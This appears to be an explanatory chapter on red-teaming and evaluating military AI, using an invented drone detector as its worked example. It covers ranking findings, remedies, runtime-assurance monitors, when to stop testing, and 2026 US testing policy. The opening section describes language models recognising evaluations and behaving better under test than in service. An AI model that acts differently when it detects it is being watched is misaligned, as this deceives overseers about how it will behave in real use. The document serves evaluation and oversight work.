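Recent language models often recognise that they are being tested. Test tasks tend to be tidier than real work, and many contain an obvious temptation, such as an unlocked file that the model has just been told not to open. Military exercises add another clue, because staff routinely mark exercise messages with the word "exercise".

A model that detects a test may behave more carefully than it would in service, so a clean result is weaker evidence. Suppose the assistant completes 300 runs without a failure. If it behaves the same way in service, its failure rate is probably no higher than 1 per cent. But if it detected the test in 240 of those runs and behaved well for that reason, only the other 60 are informative, and they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5 per cent. The team usually cannot tell which runs are informative. Some models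 write out their reasoning, and a remark such as "this may be an evaluation" is a useful sign of detection, but a model can react to clues that it is being tested without mentioning them.

Failures are easier to interpret, because an assistant that sends an unapproved flight request in a test has shown that it can. But it might have sent the request only because the situation looked unreal, so the team should repeat the task in a more realistic form before estimating how often this would happen in service.

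The team can make a test harder to recognise by building tasks from real messages, with their clutter and routine questions, and removing the exercise markings inside a sealed copy of the system. It can also run the same tasks with and without a statement that they are a test. If the assistant breaks a rule in 2 per cent of runs with the statement and 9 per cent without it, the team knows that its ordinary tests underestimate how often the assistant breaks rules. If the two rates match, the team learns less, because the assistant may have recognised the test both times.

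Records from service are the best check on whether the assistant behaves differently under test. The team can ask the brigade to keep the assistant's logs for its first month of limited use, and score a random sample by the same rules as the tests. If the failure rate is clearly higher than in the tests, and the questions were no harder, the assistant may have been behaving differently under test.

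## Judging the findings and deciding whether to field the system

After six weeks, the drone's red team has hours of video, logs and a long list of failures. The official who decides on 1 October whether infantry companies get the drone needs a much shorter summary of which failures matter, what to do about each one, and what the team did not examine.

### From a failure to a ranked finding

Just after sunrise one day in July, the detector marked nothing while four lorries drove down a tree-lined road. (The drone's results are invented, as before.) The team first tries to reproduce the failure by running the recorded video through the same version of the model. If the detector misses the lorries again, the fault lies in the model or in the software that prepares its images. If it finds them, the team should suspect the drone's processor or a video link that dropped frames. The team then flies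 over the road on other mornings, and the detector misses the convoy on 12 of 20 passes.

To find how far the failure extends, the team next changes one condition at a time until it disappears. They find that the detector misses convoys when the sun is less than about 12 degrees above the horizon and the road has trees on its sunny side. The Department of Defense warns that such regions are hard to describe concisely to operators. A pilot can follow the rule "Don't rely on the detector over tree-lined roads within 90 minutes of sunrise or sunset," although it also covers some conditions in which the detector doesn't fail.

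The team then needs to estimate how often the failure will occur by chance and how often it will occur if an enemy tries to cause it. If 5 per cent of convoys happen to be on tree-covered roads at dawn, where the detector misses about 60 per cent of them, it will miss about 3 per cent of all convoys for this reason (0.05 × 0.6). If the failures came from an automated search, the team would need to apply importance weighting before making this estimate. An enemy that routinely moved under trees at dawn could expect the detector to miss about 60 per cent of its convoys, even if it knew nothing about the model.

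A missed detection may do no harm, because an analyst is watching the same video and may spot the target. In the trials, analysts spotted 5 of the 12 convoys the detector missed, so nobody saw the convoy on 7 of the 20 passes. The team should directly measure how often both miss, instead of multiplying the detector's miss rate by the analysts' usual miss rate, because a low sun makes the picture harder for both. Smith and colleagues' impact analysis likewise aims to quantify how severely each weakness affects the whole system.

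Here are five of the findings in order of priority:

| Rank | Finding | Consequence | By chance | With an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No marks and no warning over snow | Very severe | Most winter flights in the north | The enemy only has to wait for snow |
| 2 | Misses convoys on tree-lined roads in low sun | Very severe | About 3% of convoys | Any commander who moves at dawn |
| 3 | Anyone with the maintenance password can replace the model | Very severe | Practically never | Needs one dishonest technician |
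| 4 | Marks plywood decoys | Moderate | Rarely | Cheap and easy |
| 5 | Draws its boxes slightly too large | Minor | Every flight | No benefit to the enemy |

Before the trials, the stakeholders ranked an altered model as the top risk because they considered only the consequences. It now ranks third because the team knows how easily the other two failures happen. The vendor should probably still fix it first, since making the drone reject unsigned model files takes a few days, compared with a winter to photograph enough snow.

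Some programmes score consequence and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The altered model (5 × 1) and the oversized boxes (1 × 5) would then both score 5. The scores only rank findings, so their product has no real meaning. It is safer to sort findings by consequence, and then by how easily the failure could happen by accident or be caused by an attacker, whichever is easier.

### Rating the component as well as its failures

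A list of failures covers only what the team found. Smith and colleagues also offer a rubric that rates the learned component itself as high, medium or low risk under four headings. Applied to the drone's detector, it might look like this:

| Heading | What makes the risk high | The drone's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Data that are withheld, biased or unlike those in the field | High: the brigade will fly in winter and the training images contain no snow |
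| Model evaluation | Most or all of a list of faults, such as a score that doesn't fit the mission, badly set thresholds or results that nobody can reproduce | Medium: the results are reproducible, but the contract counts vehicles, not convoys |
| Performance in the field | No one has acknowledged that conditions will change, or planned to monitor them or retrain | Medium: the vendor lists the risk but doesn't monitor incoming images |
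| Trust | No explanations, no measure of uncertainty and no defences against attack | Medium: the detector gives a confidence score but has no defences |

The rubric helps predict where undiscovered failures are likely, but it can produce odd ratings. A data set can count as medium risk if its owner has recognised its gaps and plans to fill them, so a plan to photograph snow improves the rating before any photographs are taken. A single disastrous fault, such as a confidence threshold of 0.99, may not make the model evaluation high risk, because that rating requires most or all of the listed faults. Smith and colleagues also give no rule for combining the four ratings. An overall "medium" could hide the high rating for data, so the team should report all four.

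### Choosing a remedy and testing it

| Remedy | What it changes | Main new danger | How to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model | Failures in conditions that used to be safe | Repeat the old tests, try failures the developers haven't seen, and run a new search |
| Narrower use | The orders | Users forget or ignore the limit | Watch users plan and fly missions under the limit |
| Operator warning | The display and the training | False alarms teach users to ignore it | Count missed and false warnings in trials with typical users |
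| Runtime assurance | The system around the model | It switches too late, too often or to a poor backup | Test each part alone, then all of them together |

Retraining is the only one of these options that can make the detector recognise lorries in snow. It can also damage what already works, because the detector uses the same parameters for every image, and adjusting them for snow also changes its response to green fields. Suppose the old model found 920 of 1,000 vehicles in the original test set, and the retrained one finds 910. The net loss is only 10 vehicles, but an item-by-item comparison shows that the new model misses 50 that the old one found and finds 40 that the old one missed. If 30 of those 50 are fuel tankers, retraining has reduced the weakness in snow but created a new one in detecting fuel tankers.

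This is why the Department of Defense wants regression testing, which repeats old tests after a change, to cover worst-case as well as average performance when a system keeps learning in service. A vendor's update raises the same problem.

The team should also hold back some of its failures. Suppose it has 40 failures with netting and gives the vendor 20 of them. The retrained detector finds the vehicles in 19 of those 20, but in only 8 of the 20 that the vendor never saw. It has partly memorised the examples, and its real success rate on netting is nearer 40 per cent than 95. The two halves must come from different flights. Holding cases back leaves the vendor with fewer examples to train on. A failure seen only once can't be split, so the team has to produce more like it.

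Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the review before fielding an autonomous weapon to show that the weapon's owners can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Narrowing the permitted use is quick and leaves the model unchanged, so the earlier test results still apply. The drone tracks its position and the time, so its software could switch the detector off when the sun is low and notify the analyst. Snow is harder to handle because the pilot has to notice it. A limit also creates a weakness, since an enemy who learns that the detector is off at dawn will move then.

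A warning keeps the detector available, but it works only if the system detects the bad conditions and the analyst has time to respond. The team can test both requirements with the pass criteria it used for unfamiliar conditions.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance adds a monitor and a simpler fallback to a learned component. The monitor continually checks whether the component's output is reliable enough to use. If it isn't, a switch transfers control to the fallback, which performs less well on average but is more dependable.

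Suppose a later version of the drone uses a learned controller to follow roads at low height. The fallback is an ordinary autopilot that climbs to 300 metres and circles. The Department of Defense suggests four questions for the monitor, which for this drone would be:

- Is the drone in a state that was rare in training, such as a steep bank in a gusty wind?
- Is the camera picture outside the range of the training images?
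- Is the controller asking for a sharper turn than it ever asked for in training?
- Would a slightly different picture have produced a very different command?

Suppose that on 100 of 100,000 flights the controller makes an error that would destroy the drone. The monitor catches 90 of these errors and the fallback saves 81 of those drones, so 19 are lost instead of 100. But the monitor also takes over needlessly on 2 per cent of the other flights, or about 2,000. If the fallback crashes on 1 per cent of those, perhaps by climbing into power lines, another 20 drones are lost. The total is then 39, with more than half due to false alarms. If the monitor took over needlessly on 10 per cent of the other flights, about 119 drones would be lost, more than with no monitor.

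The Department of Defense warns that runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control between the model and a fallback, creates a system of systems with failures of its own and can make faults harder to diagnose. Testers have to confirm that the monitor recognises in real time when the model is unreliable, that control switches in time in both directions, and that the fallback can do the job in the conditions where it takes over. For example, an autopilot that needs satellite navigation cannot serve as the fallback if jamming triggered the switch. The parts can also interact badly. If the monitor uses a single limit, control of a drone near that limit may switch back and forth several times a second, so engineers often set a stricter condition for returning control to the model than for taking it away. The extra equipment also needs power and cooling. If the fallback is a person, testers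 also have to check that person's attention, fatigue and reaction time.

This design suits components whose mistakes a monitor can measure, such as flying too low or turning too sharply. It suits the drone's detector less well, because the detector normally reports some roads as empty, so a monitor can't easily spot a missed lorry, and no simple program finds lorries reliably enough to serve as the fallback.

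### When to stop looking

A red team can always run more trials. It can estimate what they would reveal using a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, which built on an idea Alan Turing had during their wartime codebreaking.

Suppose random trials in simulation have produced 60 failures, which the team sorts into 14 kinds. Six of those kinds have turned up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of failures:

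6 ÷ 60 = 10 per cent

Six of the 60 failures are of a kind that appears only once. So if each of the 60 in turn is treated as the last one found, it is a new kind of failure in six cases out of 60.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the probability that a failure is of kind i. After n failures, the probability that the next is of an unseen kind is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is n times the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing that number by n gives almost the same sum, with an exponent of n − 1 instead of n.

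Six is a small count, so the true probability could be anywhere from about 4 to 22 per cent. The team may also have found far fewer than 90 per cent of the kinds of failure, because hundreds of very rare kinds could share the remaining 10 per cent, and one of them could be the worst. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts the failures. If it splits "low sun" into "low sun over trees" and "low sun over water", it may create new kinds that it has seen only once, so it should fix its categories before calculating the estimate.

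The estimate can help set the test budget. If the 60 failures came from 4,000 trials, the next trial has a 6 in 4,000 chance, or about 1 in 670, of revealing a new kind of failure. That chance is high enough to justify another trial in a simulator but far too low to justify another flight.

The estimate assumes that the failures are independent draws from the same mix of conditions. An adaptive search breaks both assumptions, because it uses each result to choose the next trial. If the search settles on tree-lined roads and returns 60 more failures of a kind the team has already found, the estimate falls to 6 ÷ 120, or 5 per cent, although the team has learned nothing about any other weakness. A search that rewards variety pushes the estimate up, because it favours new kinds of failure. The team should therefore set aside some random trials from a fixed mix of conditions and calculate the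 estimate from those alone. Even that estimate does not apply when an enemy picks the conditions.

A more practical reason to stop is that further findings would not change the decision. Once the detector has missed convoys in snow 35 times, another 35 misses will not make the official any more reluctant to field it there. The team could better spend that time on a highly ranked concern it hasn't tested. It should write its stopping rule before the trials begin, because otherwise testing will end when the money runs out or the programme manager loses patience.

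### What the team did not test

The final report has to list what the team did not test, whether for lack of resources, time, permission or imagination. It should state:

- which version of the model and software the team tested, and what has changed since;
- which conditions it left out, including combinations of conditions that it tried only one at a time;
- which parts of the system, data or code it could not examine, and who refused;
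- which opponents it did not play, and which methods the rules of engagement ruled out;
- which results come only from a simulator, and where nobody has compared that simulator with live trials;
- which users took part, and how they differ from those who will operate the system;
- which remedies nobody has retested;
- for a language model, any sign that it recognised the tests.

Each entry should explain why a condition was not tested and what could go wrong as a result. The official could easily skip "Cold weather: not tested", but can act on "The trials took place in July, so nobody knows whether the lens fogs below freezing, and a fogged lens could leave the screen empty". The limits should also go on the model card, a short document in which developers describe a model's purpose and known faults. The Department of Defense recommends these cards partly because testers can use them to plan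 their work.

### How much confidence a red team should give

Red-teaming lacks agreed standards. Two competent teams could test the same drone for six weeks and produce different lists of findings. A buyer who reads that two rival products have each "undergone red-teaming" can't tell which had the harder test. Standard reporting would partly solve this, because any team can state its access, hours, number of trials and how it ranked its findings in a common form. Standardising the attacks would be a mistake, since vendors would soon train their models to withstand those particular attacks.

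Critics are also right that no red team can prove a system has no faults, and neither can the requirements check. A red team's result is more reliable when it finds a fault than when it finds none. If it shows, for example, that anyone with a password can replace the model, the vendor has a specific fault to fix.

The most serious criticism of red-teaming is that programme managers can use it as reassurance. They can set a narrow scope, hire an inexperienced team, file the report and then tell their superiors that experts have attacked the system. More technical skill in the red team won't prevent this. It helps to make a named official accept each unresolved finding in writing, and to let the team publish the restrictions it worked under alongside its results. A reader can also ask what changed because of the exercise. The hazard review of the neural-network aircraft led to 49 changes in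 flight test procedures. If a red team's report led to no repair, no limit on use and no further test, either the system was remarkably good or nobody acted on the findings.

### The American decisions of 2026

Official pressure to field AI quickly grew in 2026. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. It set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. It also told its digital and AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

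Congress requires operational testing of major weapon programmes by law, so the board can't simply waive it. But Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09 are the department's own rules, and the board could in principle waive much of the work the manual describes, such as building independent test data and simulating attacks. The strategy sets no conditions for a waiver. It requires measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not of how often a system fails.

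The 30-day rule concerns commercial models, so it wouldn't apply to the drone's detector. A red team that needed six weeks for each new language model could not finish in time. It would have to get the model before public release, automate most of its old tests, or open the model to a few users while testing continued.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be robust, and defined robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions". This gives a red team a good answer to a vendor who calls testing outside those conditions unfair. The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and standard test methods within 120 days (by 3 October). A programme should check whether the updated directive or the test methods now apply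 to it.

Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from careful governance to fast adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious approach than the administration took in 2025. The text supports both readings, because the first compares it with the previous administration's rules and the second with this administration's first year. The memorandum's effect on testing will depend on the methods officials write and on whether anyone has time to apply them.

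The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that staff cuts since May 2025 had reduced the capacity of the Pentagon's operational test office, which had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cuts at nearly 100 civilian posts. Officers in the test office told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO gives no count of such weapons.

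A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, followed on 14 October. It covers the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, whose central division is tasked with building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then. The armed services also have their own AI testers, so the staffing figure measures only central oversight.

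According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the auditors also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI use each. Three respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified operational risks. The 10 cases were hand-picked, so they can't represent all 378. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the same audit, adds that an Air Force respondent complained of too little insight into the data and algorithms of vendors' proprietary models. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the programme's coordinating council a charter and to address the division's staffing.

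*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require reports from companies with defence AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report serious security incidents, such as theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that their information was still accurate. The senators had only proposed the bill as of October, and it would not require the Pentagon to test anything. It could still save red teams from spending weeks rediscovering what a vendor already knows, though it would not help with the drone, whose vendor is far too small to be covered.

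### The case for speed, and for more testing

The Department of War argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls obstacles such as testing rules "operational risks". The argument is serious because delay can leave soldiers without a useful system. Suppose companies without the drone meet armour unexpectedly on 10 patrols in 100, and companies with the present, flawed version do so on four. If they make 500 patrols while the vendor spends four months on improvements, fielding the present version would prevent 30 of these encounters. An old model that has passed every test may also be less safe than a new one that has passed only some. Soldiers also find problems that testers don't, and the strategy calls for their feedback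 within days.

But the calculation assumes that commanders keep sending out scouts. If they trust the empty screen and stop, the rate could rise above 10 in 100, and only a trial of the whole unit would show it. Use in the field reveals common failures quickly but rare ones slowly, and an enemy may find them first. Unlike a careless scout, who endangers one company, a fault in a shared model affects every company at once.

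Much of the conflict disappears if testing starts earlier. In a separate review of weapon testing, GAO made 13 recommendations, including that testers help shape acquisition strategies and that programmes test in repeated rounds with continuing input from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Early, repeated testing saves time only if the programme has enough testers, so the staff cuts are hard to reconcile with the strategy's aims.

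The official could approve the drone for a limited trial. On 1 October, one battalion would receive it with signed model files, the detector off in low sun, and orders not to rely on it over snow. Scouts would keep patrolling. The team would review a sample of the video every week, and the other battalions would wait until the November jamming tests were done and a retrained detector had passed the held-back cases. The official should also decide in advance what would end the trial, such as a convoy reaching the battalion unseen in conditions where the detector was supposed to work.

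The UK Ministry of Defence also allows exceptions: a team that can't yet comply with its AI directive may plan a route to compliance instead. Plans can be delayed, so this may be no stricter in practice than an American waiver. But a British team that fielded the drone without testing it in snow would still have to assess the risk and explain how it planned to comply, while the American strategy lets the board remove a non-statutory requirement without either step.
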